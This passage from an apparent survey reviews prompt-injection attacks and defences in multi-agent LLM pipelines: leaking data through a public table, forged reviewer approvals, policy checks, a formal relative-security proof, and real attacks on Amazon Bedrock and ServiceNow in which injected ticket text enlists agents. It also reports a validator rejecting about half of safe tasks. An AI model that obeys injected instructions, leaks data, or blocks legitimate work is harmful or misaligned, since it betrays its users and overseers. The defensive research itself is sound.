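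Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each with one version for an attacker who knows the database layout and one for an attacker who doesn't. They ran every version ten times with each combination of five user questions and three database sizes, for 3,000 runs per model. They also tested a variant without the notification agent, in which the attacker tries to have the numbers copied into the public table. The table shows the average number of user queries per successful attack when the attacker knows the layout, with ranges covering the three database sizes.

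| Model | Numbers emailed to the attacker | Numbers copied to the public table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 8–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 3–4 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no successes | 16–100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No successes | 9–12 |

Removing the agent that sends email did not make the system safer, and for most models it made the attack easier. The database agent could write to a table that the attacker could read, so data could be leaked by copying it into that table. Naik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 had learned to recognise phishing from suspicious email addresses, which the copying attack doesn't need. Newer models would probably resist more of these attacks, but at a company where 100 people each ask one question a day, even one success in 500 queries would leak the data within about five days.

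A strong orchestrator did not compensate for a weak sub-agent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini in the other roles, an attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 queries. With the models swapped, attacks succeeded at most once in 84 queries, and in most settings never. According to Naik and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini's paraphrase of the injection hid its purpose, so Claude did not detect it. Rewriting made this attack harder to detect, whereas Cheng and Tsao credited the reading agent's rewriting with removing the persuasive parts of an attack.

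Running CaMeL on each agent is enough to stop this attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried the attack five times with GPT-5.2, and it failed every time. Five runs are weak evidence, but the design explains why the attack failed. The database agent's planner never reads the public table's contents, so they can't make it add a query to the private table. In the job-applicant example, the attacker didn't need an extra query because the user had already asked for the private data.

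### Unverified messages and the choice of model

In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) argue that a system's structure matters much more than the model it runs on. They built a ten-agent pipeline that includes a planner, two researchers, a reviewer and a final validator, with no check on the messages between agents. They tested four attacks on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5.

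| Attack | What counts as success | Success rate across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Injection in retrieved content | The text passes through at least two hand-offs unflagged | 61–72% |
| False plans and review verdicts | The orchestrator accepts them without verification | 79–83% |
| False signals that the task is finished | The system follows less than half of its plan | 81–86% |
| Replacement of an agent by an impostor | Later agents accept and forward its message | 76–78% |

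Bappy and colleagues call prompt injection the most effective of the four attacks, although it has the lowest success rates. They also conclude that changing the model doesn't affect the success rate, and give a formula with no term for the model. But the formula assumes this independence, and the experiment doesn't establish it. Differences between the attacks' success rates are also hard to interpret, because each attack has its own definition of success.

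In MultiAgentDojo, by contrast, attacks on the same agents without CaMeL succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1 and never with GPT-5.5. Much of the disagreement is probably because the two experiments measure different events. Bappy and colleagues' injection test counts text that travels through the pipeline, which can happen with any model when messages are unchecked. MultiAgentDojo counts attacks in which an agent carries out the attacker's goal, which depends heavily on the model.

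The pipeline's review agents did little to repair the damage. After a successful injection, the system recovered the correct answer less than 10% of the time with every model. The highest recovery rate for any single attack was 22%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 against an impostor.

Bappy and colleagues recommend cryptographic checks of each agent's identity, among other measures. These checks would help against an impostor but not against boundary laundering, in which every message comes from its stated sender. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) finds a similar limit in its experiments. Software that checks every protected action can reject invalid authorisations, but a compromised agent with valid credentials can still sign a false claim that satisfies the policy, and the database agent's signature in the OMNI-LEAK attack would also have been genuine.

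## A forged approval in a four-agent pipeline

Some multi-agent systems place a reviewer between the agent that reads untrusted content and the software that acts, so an attacker has good reason to forge the reviewer's approval. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built such a system and replaced its reviewer with a routine that approved everything. Signing the approval gave no protection once the attacker had the signing key, but a fixed list of permitted actions stopped every unsafe action.

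### Two checks before execution

Only two of the pipeline's four roles use a language model, and both use the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open model.

| Role | Task | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Passes each task to the other roles in a fixed order | No |
| Researcher | Retrieves and summarises documents | Yes |
| Validator | Approves or rejects the proposed action | Yes |
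| Executor | Runs approved actions on an email database | No |

The database holds the headers of 1,000 messages from the Enron email collection, and the executor's tools can make real changes to it. The researchers wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, covering 13 types of action. Each task has a scope, meaning the resources it would touch. They ran every task with three random seeds, for 180 trials per condition.

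With both checks on, the executor runs an action only if

valid(*token*, *task*) and (*action*, *scope*) ∈ *P*

The token is a code computed from the approval and a secret key. It is valid for one task and can be used only once. *P* is the set of permitted combinations of action and scope. The software that checks a combination against *P* does not use the validator's opinion or the retrieved documents as input.

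### An attacker who holds the key

In the main attack, which Safin and colleagues call memory poisoning, a routine takes the validator's place. It approves every task and uses the signing key to produce a valid token. The researchers then switched the two checks on and off separately, using one seed:

| Checks switched on | Unsafe tasks that ran |
|---|---|
| None | 24 of 24 |
| Token only | 24 of 24 |
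| Policy only | 0 of 24 |
| Token and policy | 0 of 24 |

Safin and colleagues separately report the Judgment Bypass Rate, the share of attacked unsafe tasks in which the attack got past the validator's review. The rate was 100% in all four conditions, with or without the checks. If they had reported only the final actions, readers could have taken the zeros to mean that the validator had resisted the attack.

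A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the action, but not that the action is permitted. A system that checks only signatures therefore lets anyone with the key authorise anything. The token's failure was predictable from how signatures work, but the mistake is easy to make in a multi-agent system, where a signed message from the reviewer can look like proof that the review took place.

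Tokens still help against an attacker without the key, who could otherwise forge an approval or reuse an old one. Safin and colleagues did not test that kind of attacker. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) considers an attacker who controls the output of every model and can also steal a credential. It aims to make a stolen credential useless outside the process that received it.

It also matters who signs. In *AgentCap* (2026), a policy engine signs the tokens, so each token records a decision about a particular action and resource. A gateway checks that the token matches the request, hasn't expired and has permitted calls left. An agent can delegate its token to another agent, but the new token must name the same action and resource and can't last longer or allow more calls. In such a design, taking over a reviewing agent would not by itself give an attacker a signing key.

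### A false approval that backfired

The second attack is an ordinary prompt injection. The researcher retrieves a document that claims the task has already passed review and gives a confidence score and a supposed source. The validator, which read a summary of the document, treated the claim as suspicious and approved none of the unsafe tasks, but it also rejected about half of the safe ones.

| Setting | Safe tasks blocked | Unsafe tasks the validator approved |
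|---|---|---|
| No checks | 59.3% | 0% |
| Both checks | 49.1% | 0% |
| Both checks and a filtering agent | 7.4% | 4.2% |

The drop from 59.3% to 49.1% came from variation in the validator's decisions between runs. The checks did not cause it, because they can only block tasks that the validator has already approved. The 95% confidence interval for the 49.1% is 28% to 70%. Safin and colleagues give no rate for honest documents, so part of the 49.1% may be the validator's normal caution.

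The filtering agent, called the Observer, is one more call to the same model. It removes claims of earlier approval from the researcher's summary before the validator reads it, and it can't approve or block anything. The Observer restored most of the lost utility, but without those claims as an obvious warning sign, the validator approved three of 72 unsafe tasks. The executor's checks stopped all three.

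With the policy check on, the system worked best when a routine that approved everything replaced the genuine validator. All 36 safe tasks finished, and the policy blocked all 24 unsafe ones. The genuine validator could only make that result worse, because the policy already decided every task correctly. A validator would be more useful in an application whose policy leaves some cases undecided.

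### The evidence behind the zeros

A working validator approved unsafe tasks three times in the experiment, each time after the filter had removed the suspicious text. These are the only reported cases in which a real model's error reached the executor. The injected claim was very conspicuous, and Safin and colleagues warn that a more plausible one might fool both the filter and the validator. Memory poisoning replaced the model with a routine, so its 100% bypass rate followed from the test's design. The document attack caused no unsafe action even with the checks off, so the checks had nothing to prevent.

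The test was also easy for the policy. In most runs, *P* came from the same labels that the researchers used to score the results, so the absence of unsafe actions shows only that the software enforced the list it had. The researchers repeated the attacks with a second policy, written by hand without access to the labels, and again no unsafe action ran. But they had also written the tasks, and the second policy agreed with all 60 labels. A company's policy will rarely fit its employees' requests so well.

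Even so, the guarantee doesn't depend on how realistic the attacks were. Choosing *P* is the practical difficulty, but once it is chosen, the executor runs nothing outside it, whatever the researcher and validator write, as long as neither can change *P* or reach the database another way.

### Who writes the rules

Two other projects also check actions in software. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) uses a fixed set of hand-written rules for an agent that can run shell commands. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write new rules for each request.

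| | Safin and colleagues | Jing | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the rules | The researchers | The researcher | A language model |
| What the test counts | Unsafe tasks that run | Disguised dangerous actions that the software permits | Injections that achieve the attacker's goal |
| Rate without the defence | 100% | 98.3% | 39.9% |
| Rate with the defence | 0% | 7.7% | 1.0% |
| Legitimate tasks lost | None through the checks | 11.1% | Few, in their own tests |

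The rates are not comparable. Jing's test begins with a dangerous action the agent has already proposed, whereas in Progent's test on AgentDojo, an injection also had to get the model to follow it.

Jing's system divides the work between a planner, a gate with 17 rules, an executor and an auditor. Rules for shell commands are hard to write because the same deletion can be done with a shortened file name, an environment variable or a small Python program. The rules and related checks permitted 30.8% of 117 disguised actions. An operating-system sandbox, which limits where a program can write however the command is phrased, reduced this to 7.7%.

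That last figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. In a test of the real sandbox, five of 66 actions took effect (7.6%), but they were not the ones the simulation had predicted. One deleted a file outside the agent's workspace, because the sandbox restricted deletions only on the disk volume that held the workspace. The sandbox also caused the whole loss of utility by blocking six of 54 ordinary tasks that the rules had allowed, because it let the agent write in fewer places than the rules did.

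Jing also found that an approval must cover exactly what will run. An early version tied it to a description of the action, so an agent could get a harmless file approved, change the file and then run it. In two of seven tests, this attack deleted a decoy file. The gate now records a digest of the approved file, and the executor checks that the file still matches the digest just before running it. None of the seven attacks worked after that change. Another early version let agents reuse approvals, so Jing made each one valid only once.

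For comparison, Jing asked three current models to judge actions themselves, with instructions to require approval for anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5 let through 90% of 59 disguised actions, and GPT-6 Astra let through all of them. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming the agent would approve its own request. This overstates the danger when a person answers the request, but Jing's own system was scored the same way.

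Progent adapts its rules to the task. Suppose the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The rule-writing model at first allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading other messages and posting a summary on Slack, so the model then proposes rules that allow both. If one of those messages contains an injected instruction to send the inbox to an outside address, the model may propose a rule allowing that too.

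A separate program, a solver for logical formulas, compares each proposal with the current rules. If *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

Any other change needs approval, which a developer can leave to a person or to a fixed setting. This guarantees that the set of allowed calls never grows without approval, but not that the first set was small enough. If an early rule allows Slack messages to anyone, injected text could make the model narrow the rule to the attacker's account. The solver would accept this because the old rule already allowed that recipient.

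Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0% attack success rate with GPT-4o and a setting that approved every expansion, to represent a careless user. The solver's comparison could not stop anything under that setting, so the result measures how well the model wrote rules and does not test the guarantee. The rate was 2.5% when the first set of rules was left unchanged, and 0% with a simulated careful reviewer. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so such review would take fairly little effort.

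Progent caused a modest loss of utility in an independent test. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of tasks without Progent and 57.9% with it. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 34.7% to 3.6%.

### Permitted actions with the wrong content or purpose

Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the tool calls required for the user's task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of these attacks, with 90 cases from office work, software projects and an online marketplace. In one, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which lists $899.99. The buyer's evidence cites a false rule that adds $175 for repairs. If the agent believes the rule, it makes the refund required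 by the task, but for $1,074.99.

Across five models, such attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% with Progent. Progent's rules usually allowed the necessary tool, and the attack changed only a value that the agent had to look up during the task. This is consistent with Progent's 1.0% attack success rate on AgentDojo, because most injections there ask for an additional action.

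A stricter policy can catch some of these errors. For example, it could require the refund to equal the amount in the order record, but someone has to think of that rule beforehand. *Agenra* (2026), which uses a formally verified core to check tool calls, can't enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. The paper also acknowledges that a compromised directory can supply the wrong address even when the software follows its lookup rule correctly.

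A policy that checks only provenance has a similar gap when a value comes from a trusted source but isn't the one the user meant. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to their manager, but the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. In 50 tests of this type, checking provenance alone let every wrong value through. The paper's system, IntentFlow, also compares the value with what the user authorised, and it blocked all 50.

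IntentFlow was less effective at protecting content. In a larger test, 24 of 200 attacks succeeded, all by changing an email's subject, an event's description or the text of a file. The agent has to compose such text from what it reads, so a rule can't specify it in advance, and an attacker can put a phishing message in an email to the correct recipient. The researchers also gave the software a correct statement of the user's intent for every task. A real system would have to infer the intent from the request and would sometimes get it wrong.

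The purpose of an action may not appear in the call. *TACT-Bench* (2026) describes a software guard that checks the arguments and the state of the database but can't see the conversation, so it allows a transfer of information to a verified contact even when something said earlier makes the transfer improper. A harmful purpose can also be spread over several calls. In an example from *ToolGuardian* (2026), one tool reads database records and another updates a GitHub project. Each call is acceptable alone, but together they can carry private records out of the company, so a rule has to cover the sequence.

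The policy used by Safin and colleagues receives only the action and its scope. If it allows an agent to delete messages from a folder, the agent can delete the wrong one. Asking the user to approve the exact arguments would cover more of these cases, but a user who saw only a refund of $1,074.99 would still have to open the order record to know that the refund was wrong.

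## A machine-checked proof about withdrawing tools

Jing's gate and Progent's solver inspect each proposed call. Under a cruder rule, the software withdraws an agent's dangerous tools once the agent has read text that a stranger may have written, regardless of what its calls contain. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey proves that, under stated conditions, this rule stops injections from revealing anything that the user's task would not reveal anyway.

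Isabelle/HOL checked the result. This program accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. The theory and its examples take up about 31,600 lines. Claude Code helped write the theorems and proofs, but this matters little for their correctness because Isabelle checked each proof. Isabelle can't check whether the definitions describe a real agent, so any doubts about the result should be about the definitions.

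### Why noninterference rejects a useful assistant

As in CaMeL, a trusted planner fixes the whole plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. A monitor, which is ordinary software, allows or denies each tool call and each read. The attacker writes some of the content the agent reads, and also sees some of the agent's calls, such as emails to the attacker's own address.

Noninterference is the classical definition of keeping a secret in such a system. Let *seen*(*s*, *a*) be everything the attacker sees when the user's private data are *s* and the attacker has sent the text *a*. The system has noninterference if

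*seen*(*s*₁, *a*) = *seen*(*s*₂, *a*) for all *s*₁, *s*₂ and *a*

The attacker then learns nothing about the private data, because any other data would have looked the same from outside. The theorem in *The LLMbda Calculus* is a probabilistic version of this.

Suppose Alice wants an assistant to answer every emailed meeting request with the times she is free. If she is free on Tuesday in one run and on Thursday in another, the same request gets two different replies. The assistant therefore violates noninterference, although it did what Alice wanted. The usual remedy is a policy that lists what the system may reveal, but someone has to write a new one for each task.

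Calling an agent insecure whenever its model obeys an injection would also be too strict. If an attacker's email contains an instruction to send Alice's free times and the assistant complies, the attacker learns only what they could have learned by asking politely.

### Comparing the agent with one that never obeys

Relative security compares the deployed agent with a reference agent. The reference follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted content and only uses it as data. If *ref*(*s*, *b*) is what the attacker sees from the reference, the deployed agent is relatively secure when, in simplified form,

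*seen*(*s*₁, *a*) ≠ *seen*(*s*₂, *a*) implies *ref*(*s*₁, *b*) ≠ *ref*(*s*₂, *b*) for some text *b*

If an injection *a* lets the attacker tell two possible sets of private data apart, some text *b*, which may differ from *a*, must also let the attacker tell them apart through the reference. For the calendar assistant, *a* is the order to send the free times and *b* is a genuine meeting request, so the assistant passes. If the assistant can also read a password-reset code and an injection makes it include the code in its reply, it fails, because no email makes the reference send that code.

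The idea comes from research on processors, which save time by carrying out some instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploited this to read secrets. In *Relative security*, Dongol, Griffin and Popescu (2024) asked whether such a shortcut leaks anything that the program would not leak without it. Derrick, Dongol and colleagues (2025) published the journal version, also titled *Relative Security*. The proofs about agents reuse an Isabelle library of the same name, which handles both programs that finish and programs that run for ever.

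Because relative security compares only two sets of private data at a time, it can accept an agent that leaks an entire secret. Suppose the plan lets anyone guess a four-digit code and replies whether the guess is right, and an injection makes the agent send the code itself. Relative security accepts this because, for any two codes, guessing the first would tell them apart through the reference, even though one wrong guess rules out only one of 10,000 codes. Dongol therefore also defines uniform relative security, which requires a replacement text that does not depend on the secret. The agent that sends the code fails this stricter test, but the theorem about withdrawing tools satisfies it.

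### The fence theorem

Suppose Alice asks for a summary of an email. The plan is to look up her account number, read the email and show her a summary. The plan includes no outgoing call, but the agent also has a tool that fetches web pages. The attacker's email makes the model put the account number in a web address on the attacker's server and fetch it, which leaks the number to the attacker. The reference never fetches anything, whatever the email contains, so this summariser is not relatively secure.

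The fenced summariser has the same plan, but its monitor withdraws the fetching tool when the agent reads the email. The model can still attempt the call, but the monitor denies it without giving the attacker any visible sign.

A fence is a monitor that withdraws a fixed set of tools, *R*, at the first untrusted read. The theorem has two premises about *R*:

1. *R* contains every tool that an injection can call.
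2. No trusted input, such as a later message from the user, restores a tool in *R*.

The agent is then relatively secure against an attacker who sees the contents and order of its messages. This holds for every plan, whichever texts the model obeys and whenever it obeys them, as long as the timing is fixed in advance.

The deployed agent departs from the reference only when its model makes an injected call. This can happen only after untrusted text has entered the model's context, and by then the monitor has withdrawn the tool. The call therefore has no visible effect, and the plan continues from the same place. So every run of the deployed agent matches a run of the reference with the same private data, attacker's texts and visible messages.

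A related theorem shows that any limit on what the reference reveals also holds for a relatively secure agent. A developer can therefore check how much a plan discloses without considering injections. If the plan makes no outgoing calls, as with the fenced summariser, the agent satisfies noninterference.

Within its conditions, the theorem holds even for the model most useful to an attacker. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, fails in this worst case because, for any marking that preserves the text, some possible model treats the marked version exactly as another model treats the original. This result doesn't show how often a particular model would ignore the marking.

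### What the theorem assumes

The theorem models an injection as a single tool call whose result the plan never uses. A more powerful injection could run several steps. Suppose the plan reads a secret and an email, then sends the email's text back to its author. An injected program could copy the secret into the variable that holds the text, and the plan's own call would send it. The fence wouldn't prevent this, because the plan needs the sending tool and the injected program makes no tool call.

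A second theorem covers injected programs if they run in a sandbox that discards their changes to the plan's variables. The fence must also block their reads, not just their calls. Otherwise a program could open one of two pages on the attacker's server, depending on the secret, and the attacker would see which one.

The proof also assumes that the model obeys injected instructions on a schedule fixed in advance. The attacker may choose any schedule, and the injected call may contain any of the agent's secrets, but when the model obeys can't depend on a secret or on whether the monitor denied an earlier call. This is a substantial simplification, because a real model may have both kinds of information in its context. Dongol leaves models that use this information to future work.

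The remaining assumptions concern the software and its surroundings:

| Assumption | How a real system could break it |
|---|---|
| The interpreter follows the plan exactly | The model can skip or change steps |
| Every call and untrusted read goes through the monitor | The agent also has a browser that the monitor doesn't control |
| Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor allows the read | The application loads the text automatically |
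| The attacker can't see denials | An error message or public log reveals them |
| The attacker can't see internal steps | Showing the user an answer loads an image from the attacker's server |
| A fresh session removes everything the model kept from untrusted text | Stored memories carry over |
| The attacker can't write to trusted sources | A calendar accepts invitations from outsiders |

In the proof, the attacker also can't respond to a tool call, so the proof doesn't cover a search engine that the attacker controls. Such a search engine could choose its results after seeing a query that contains private data.

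The observer in the theorem sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. The definition also compares only runs in which the same number of messages reaches the attacker between one read and the next, which can hide a leak in other designs. For example, suppose a monitor allows the agent to fetch only a newsletter. An injection can make the agent request the newsletter when a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. The monitor blocks the second request, so the attacker can learn the secret from whether a request arrives. The definition doesn't compare these two runs because their message counts differ. The fence doesn't have this problem, because its proof matches every visible message with one from the reference.

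### Where the fence goes

A plan can also raise a fence itself, by calling a tool that locks the sending tool for the rest of the run. Three versions differ only in when they do this:

| Agent | Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read the email, read a secret, lock | An injection can send the secret before the lock |
| Middle fence | Read the email, lock, read a secret | An injection can send private data already in memory |
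| Early fence | Lock before reading the email | Secure against every one-call injection |

In a processor, a barrier just before the instruction that leaks data is enough to prevent the leak. A prompt injection introduces its own tool call that leaks data, and the model may make that call at any moment after reading the injection. The tools therefore have to be withdrawn before the model first reads untrusted content.

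An agent that handles one request after another needs its withdrawn tools back. Suppose it receives a private report each day and then reads an email. If each new report restores the sending tool while yesterday's email is still in the context, the model can obey instructions in that email and send today's report. Restoring tools only when a new session clears the context prevents this. Because such an agent never stops, its proof also requires that the model cannot keep obeying injections forever.

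Johann Rehberger showed in 2024 that long-term memory can defeat fresh sessions as a defence. A document or web page made ChatGPT store an instruction, which every later conversation loaded. ChatGPT then put the user's messages into the addresses of images, and loading the images sent the messages to the attacker. In Dongol's model of this attack, the fence fails if the software treats the memory as part of a fresh session, but works if loading the memory counts as an untrusted read.

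Another model covers an attack on a coding agent that had access to both public and private projects on GitHub. A stranger's bug report made the agent publish private data in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. Withdrawing the pull-request tool as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text stops this attack. But the user had asked the agent to deal with the open bug reports, which may require a pull request, and withdrawing the tool would block that one too.

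Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference also runs under the monitor and loses the same tool. Even a monitor that denies every call satisfies relative security, so developers have to measure utility separately.

### Approving a tool or an exact call

User approval can let an agent send messages after it has read untrusted text, but whether this is safe depends on what the user approves. Suppose an agent repeatedly reads an email, asks Alice to approve a reply and sends it. If her approval permits the next message whatever it contains, an injection can make the model send her private data to the attacker first. The monitor then denies Alice's own reply because the approval has been used. A limit of one message per task fails in the same way, unless the agent sends its planned message before reading the email.

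Suppose instead that Alice approves the exact arguments of the call. An injected message then gets through only if it is identical to her reply, so the attacker can't send anything she did not approve. The agent is relatively secure, provided injections can call only the sending tool and the model doesn't obey them for ever. This agrees with Jing's finding that an approval must cover exactly what will run.

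A small leak remains if the attacker can time the replies. Suppose the injection makes an agent try to send a piece of private data. If the data equals the approved reply, the monitor allows the injected call, and the message leaves one step earlier than planned. Otherwise the approved reply leaves at the usual time. The message is the same in both cases, but the attacker can learn from its timing whether the data matched the reply.

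### Dual LLM agents and visible refusals

In a dual LLM system, an injection can change only the reading agent's answers, so the fence theorem doesn't apply. Dongol analyses three such agents separately.

In the plain version, the plan is to read Alice's private notes and the attacker's email, ask the reading agent for a reply based on both, and send the reply to the attacker. An injection makes the reading agent quote the notes, so they leak even though the control flow is exactly as planned. The leak depends on the plan giving the notes to the reading agent, because that agent's answer can use only what it receives.

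The second version adds tags like CaMeL's. An answer counts as private if any of its inputs was private, and the monitor refuses to send private values. The agent is secure whatever the reading agent writes, but it never replies, because the honest reply also came from the notes.

A refused call can still leak information. If the attacker can see its arguments, for instance in a public log, the reading agent can put the notes into a reply that the monitor will refuse. In this case, the attacker learns nothing from the refused tool's name alone. But if a private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool, an injection can make the agent call that tool, and a visible refusal reveals the setting even without the arguments.

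The third version keeps the tags but sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the reading agent's answer. Both numbers are public constants, so they pass the tag check. An injection can make the answer depend on the notes, and the number then reveals one bit about them. These tags correspond to CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL's strict mode should prevent the leak, but the proof does not include that mode.

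### Harmful actions that leak nothing

Relative security does not cover the damage an injected payment can do without revealing private data. Dongol's follow-up, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, applies the same comparison to actions. An agent has relative integrity if, for any sequence of actions an attacker can make it carry out, the reference could also have carried out that sequence with the same trusted inputs, though perhaps with different untrusted text.

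Suppose the user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. An injection that adds a second payment fails the test, because no invoice makes the reference pay twice, but one that replaces Bob with the attacker passes, because an ordinary invoice naming the attacker would have had the same effect. Relative integrity therefore does not protect against a false invoice. Browser agents have the same limit when an approved plan uses false data.

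The fence theorem extends to relative integrity under similar conditions, but the fence again blocks some legitimate actions. In a model of one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the fence withdraws the payment tool when the agent reads the bill, so the agent can't pay the genuine bill either. Allowing payments only to a list of known companies would block payments to the attacker's account and let the agent pay the bill. An injection could still make the agent pay a listed company twice.

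An agent can have both relative security and relative integrity and still be vulnerable. In one example, a support desk's reading agent sees a customer's email and the correct credential, and decides whether they match. An injection makes the agent accept anyone, so an attacker can get every customer's order details with a single email. Relative security allows this because the reference already reveals whether a guessed credential is right. Relative integrity allows it because an honest customer with the right credential gets the same reply.

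The support desk lacks a third property, relative robustness, which requires the same runs of the reference to reproduce both the leak and the actions. It lacks the property because no single email obtains two customers' orders from the reference. It would have the property if the reading agent only extracted the credential and ordinary code compared it with the correct one.

Recorded answers from *Tensor Trust*, a game in which players protect accounts with prompts, show that the problem is realistic. Players had tried one input on 77 defences that accepted their own access code and refused a wrong guess, and it broke 43 of them. The recordings are more than two years old, so the rate is a poor guide to current models.

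### From one agent to a pipeline

The theorem does not cover multi-agent systems or side channels such as the size of encrypted network packets. It also excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, because they have no plan fixed before the first untrusted read to compare against. Twin Agent's acting agent and both of Cheng and Tsao's agents work this way.

A reading agent resembles an agent with a fence in place from the start, since it never holds the tools that a fence would withdraw. This suggests that the theorem may bear on tool partitioning, although that is an inference and not one of Dongol's results. The leaky summariser supports the comparison, because it is secure with either the inbox tool or the fetching tool alone but leaks when it has both. The Isabelle files for *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* also contain a proof that separating untrusted sources from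 the tools an injection could call gives relative integrity.

The resemblance does not extend to the summary that the reading agent passes to the acting agent, because an injection can influence that summary. If the acting agent's monitor treats the summary as trusted, the attacker can write to a trusted source, which the theorem assumes is impossible. If the monitor treats it as untrusted, a fence withdraws the acting agent's tools as soon as that agent reads the summary, leaving it unable to act.

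A proof for a whole pipeline would first need to define a reference pipeline in which no model obeys untrusted content, including what an honest reading agent would pass on. Each agent's messages would then have to satisfy the assumptions made about the next agent's input, as they do under multi-CaMeL's rule about messages.

Researchers have used this kind of reasoning for programs that run at the same time. Nipkow announced an Isabelle formalisation of a method that analyses each part separately, using assumptions about what the others do with shared resources. But that method establishes noninterference, which the calendar assistant would not satisfy.

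Relative security also makes agents harder to combine. It lets the reference reproduce each leak with different attacker text, but in a pipeline one attacker text may affect several agents, so the replacements chosen for one agent would have to be consistent with those for the next. Fenced agents would be easier to combine in this respect, because their proof leaves the attacker's text unchanged.

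## Separated agents in commercial products

In commercial products, administrators can configure which tools each agent has, and the vendor's defaults apply if they change nothing. Security companies have demonstrated attacks on two such products, Amazon Bedrock and ServiceNow's Now Assist. Neither attack depended on a mistake in how tools were assigned, because the attacker's request could reach an agent that already had the necessary tool.

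### Amazon Bedrock: requests forwarded word for word

Amazon Bedrock lets developers build agents and specify which tools each one may call. Several agents can work under a supervisor, which splits up the user's request and combines the answers. A developer can also add a router, which passes simple requests straight to one agent and leaves complex or ambiguous ones to the supervisor.

*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes attacks on both arrangements. It comes from Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI systems. The researchers used a sample energy-efficiency application from AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

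| Agent | Task | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Divides requests among the others | A general description of each of the other agents |
| Solar panel agent | Advises on solar panels and opens support tickets | A paraphrase of its instructions, and a fraudulent ticket for a refund and free credits |
| Peak load agent | Optimises energy use at peak times | The purpose, inputs and outputs of its tools |
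| Forecasting agent | Forecasts energy consumption | No separate attack described |

The attacker in this test was an ordinary user of the chatbot who put the malicious text in their own messages. Unit 42 first worked out whether the application had a router, then asked the supervisor about the other agents. The supervisor's standard prompt tells it not to reveal its agents and tools, but the researchers avoided this restriction by asking for a general description of what they could do. They could then address a request to a particular agent and tell the supervisor to forward it unchanged.

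The solar panel agent is meant to open tickets only for solar panel problems that the system can't resolve automatically. According to its log, the ticketing tool ran with the attacker's exact text. This didn't require any other agent to exceed its tool list, and no software compared the ticket's content with its purpose. Unit 42 recommends that tools check their inputs strictly, which amounts to a policy check before execution. Whether anyone would have paid the refund depends on how a company processes its tickets.

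Routing creates a further gap because simple requests go directly to a specialised agent and would skip any check that only the supervisor performs.

Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. The agents ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with default prompts, and the researchers had left off both the pre-processing step that classifies requests and Guardrails, which filters inputs and outputs. AWS suggested switching on the Guardrails filter for prompt attacks, and Unit 42 confirmed that it stopped every attack in the study. But the researchers had developed those attacks with the filter off, and the detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well against attacks that weren't adapted to them. The filter doesn't close the route from the chatbot to the ticket tool.

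### ServiceNow: one agent enlists another

Companies use ServiceNow's software to handle support tickets and other internal requests. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, showed how text in a ticket could make one of ServiceNow's Now Assist agents enlist a more powerful one. The Hacker News (2025) reported the findings in November.

Costello used two of ServiceNow's stock agents. One categorises incident tickets. According to ServiceNow's *Example AI agent*, it reads the ticket, chooses a category and the equipment concerned, and writes these into the ticket without asking the user for input. The other can fetch, create and update records, as ServiceNow's *Record management AI agent* sets out. The attack ran as follows:

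1. A user who may create tickets, but may not read other people's, puts instructions in the description of a new ticket.
2. An administrator asks the categorising agent to process that ticket.
3. The agent follows the instructions and enlists the record agent. Together they copy the text of a ticket that the attacker can't open into the attacker's own ticket.
4. The attacker opens their ticket and reads the copied text.

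ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was turned on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email data out of the company.

Three defaults made this possible. Both available language models supported agent discovery, which lets agents find each other. Agents published to the same assistant automatically joined the same team. Each published agent was "discoverable", so when one agent couldn't finish a task, a program called the Orchestrator could search the team for another that could.

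An administrator could easily miss the effect of the last setting. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* defines a discoverable agent as one that the system invokes when the agent matches what a user says. In AppOmni's test, the setting also exposed the record agent to a request that began in a stranger's ticket.

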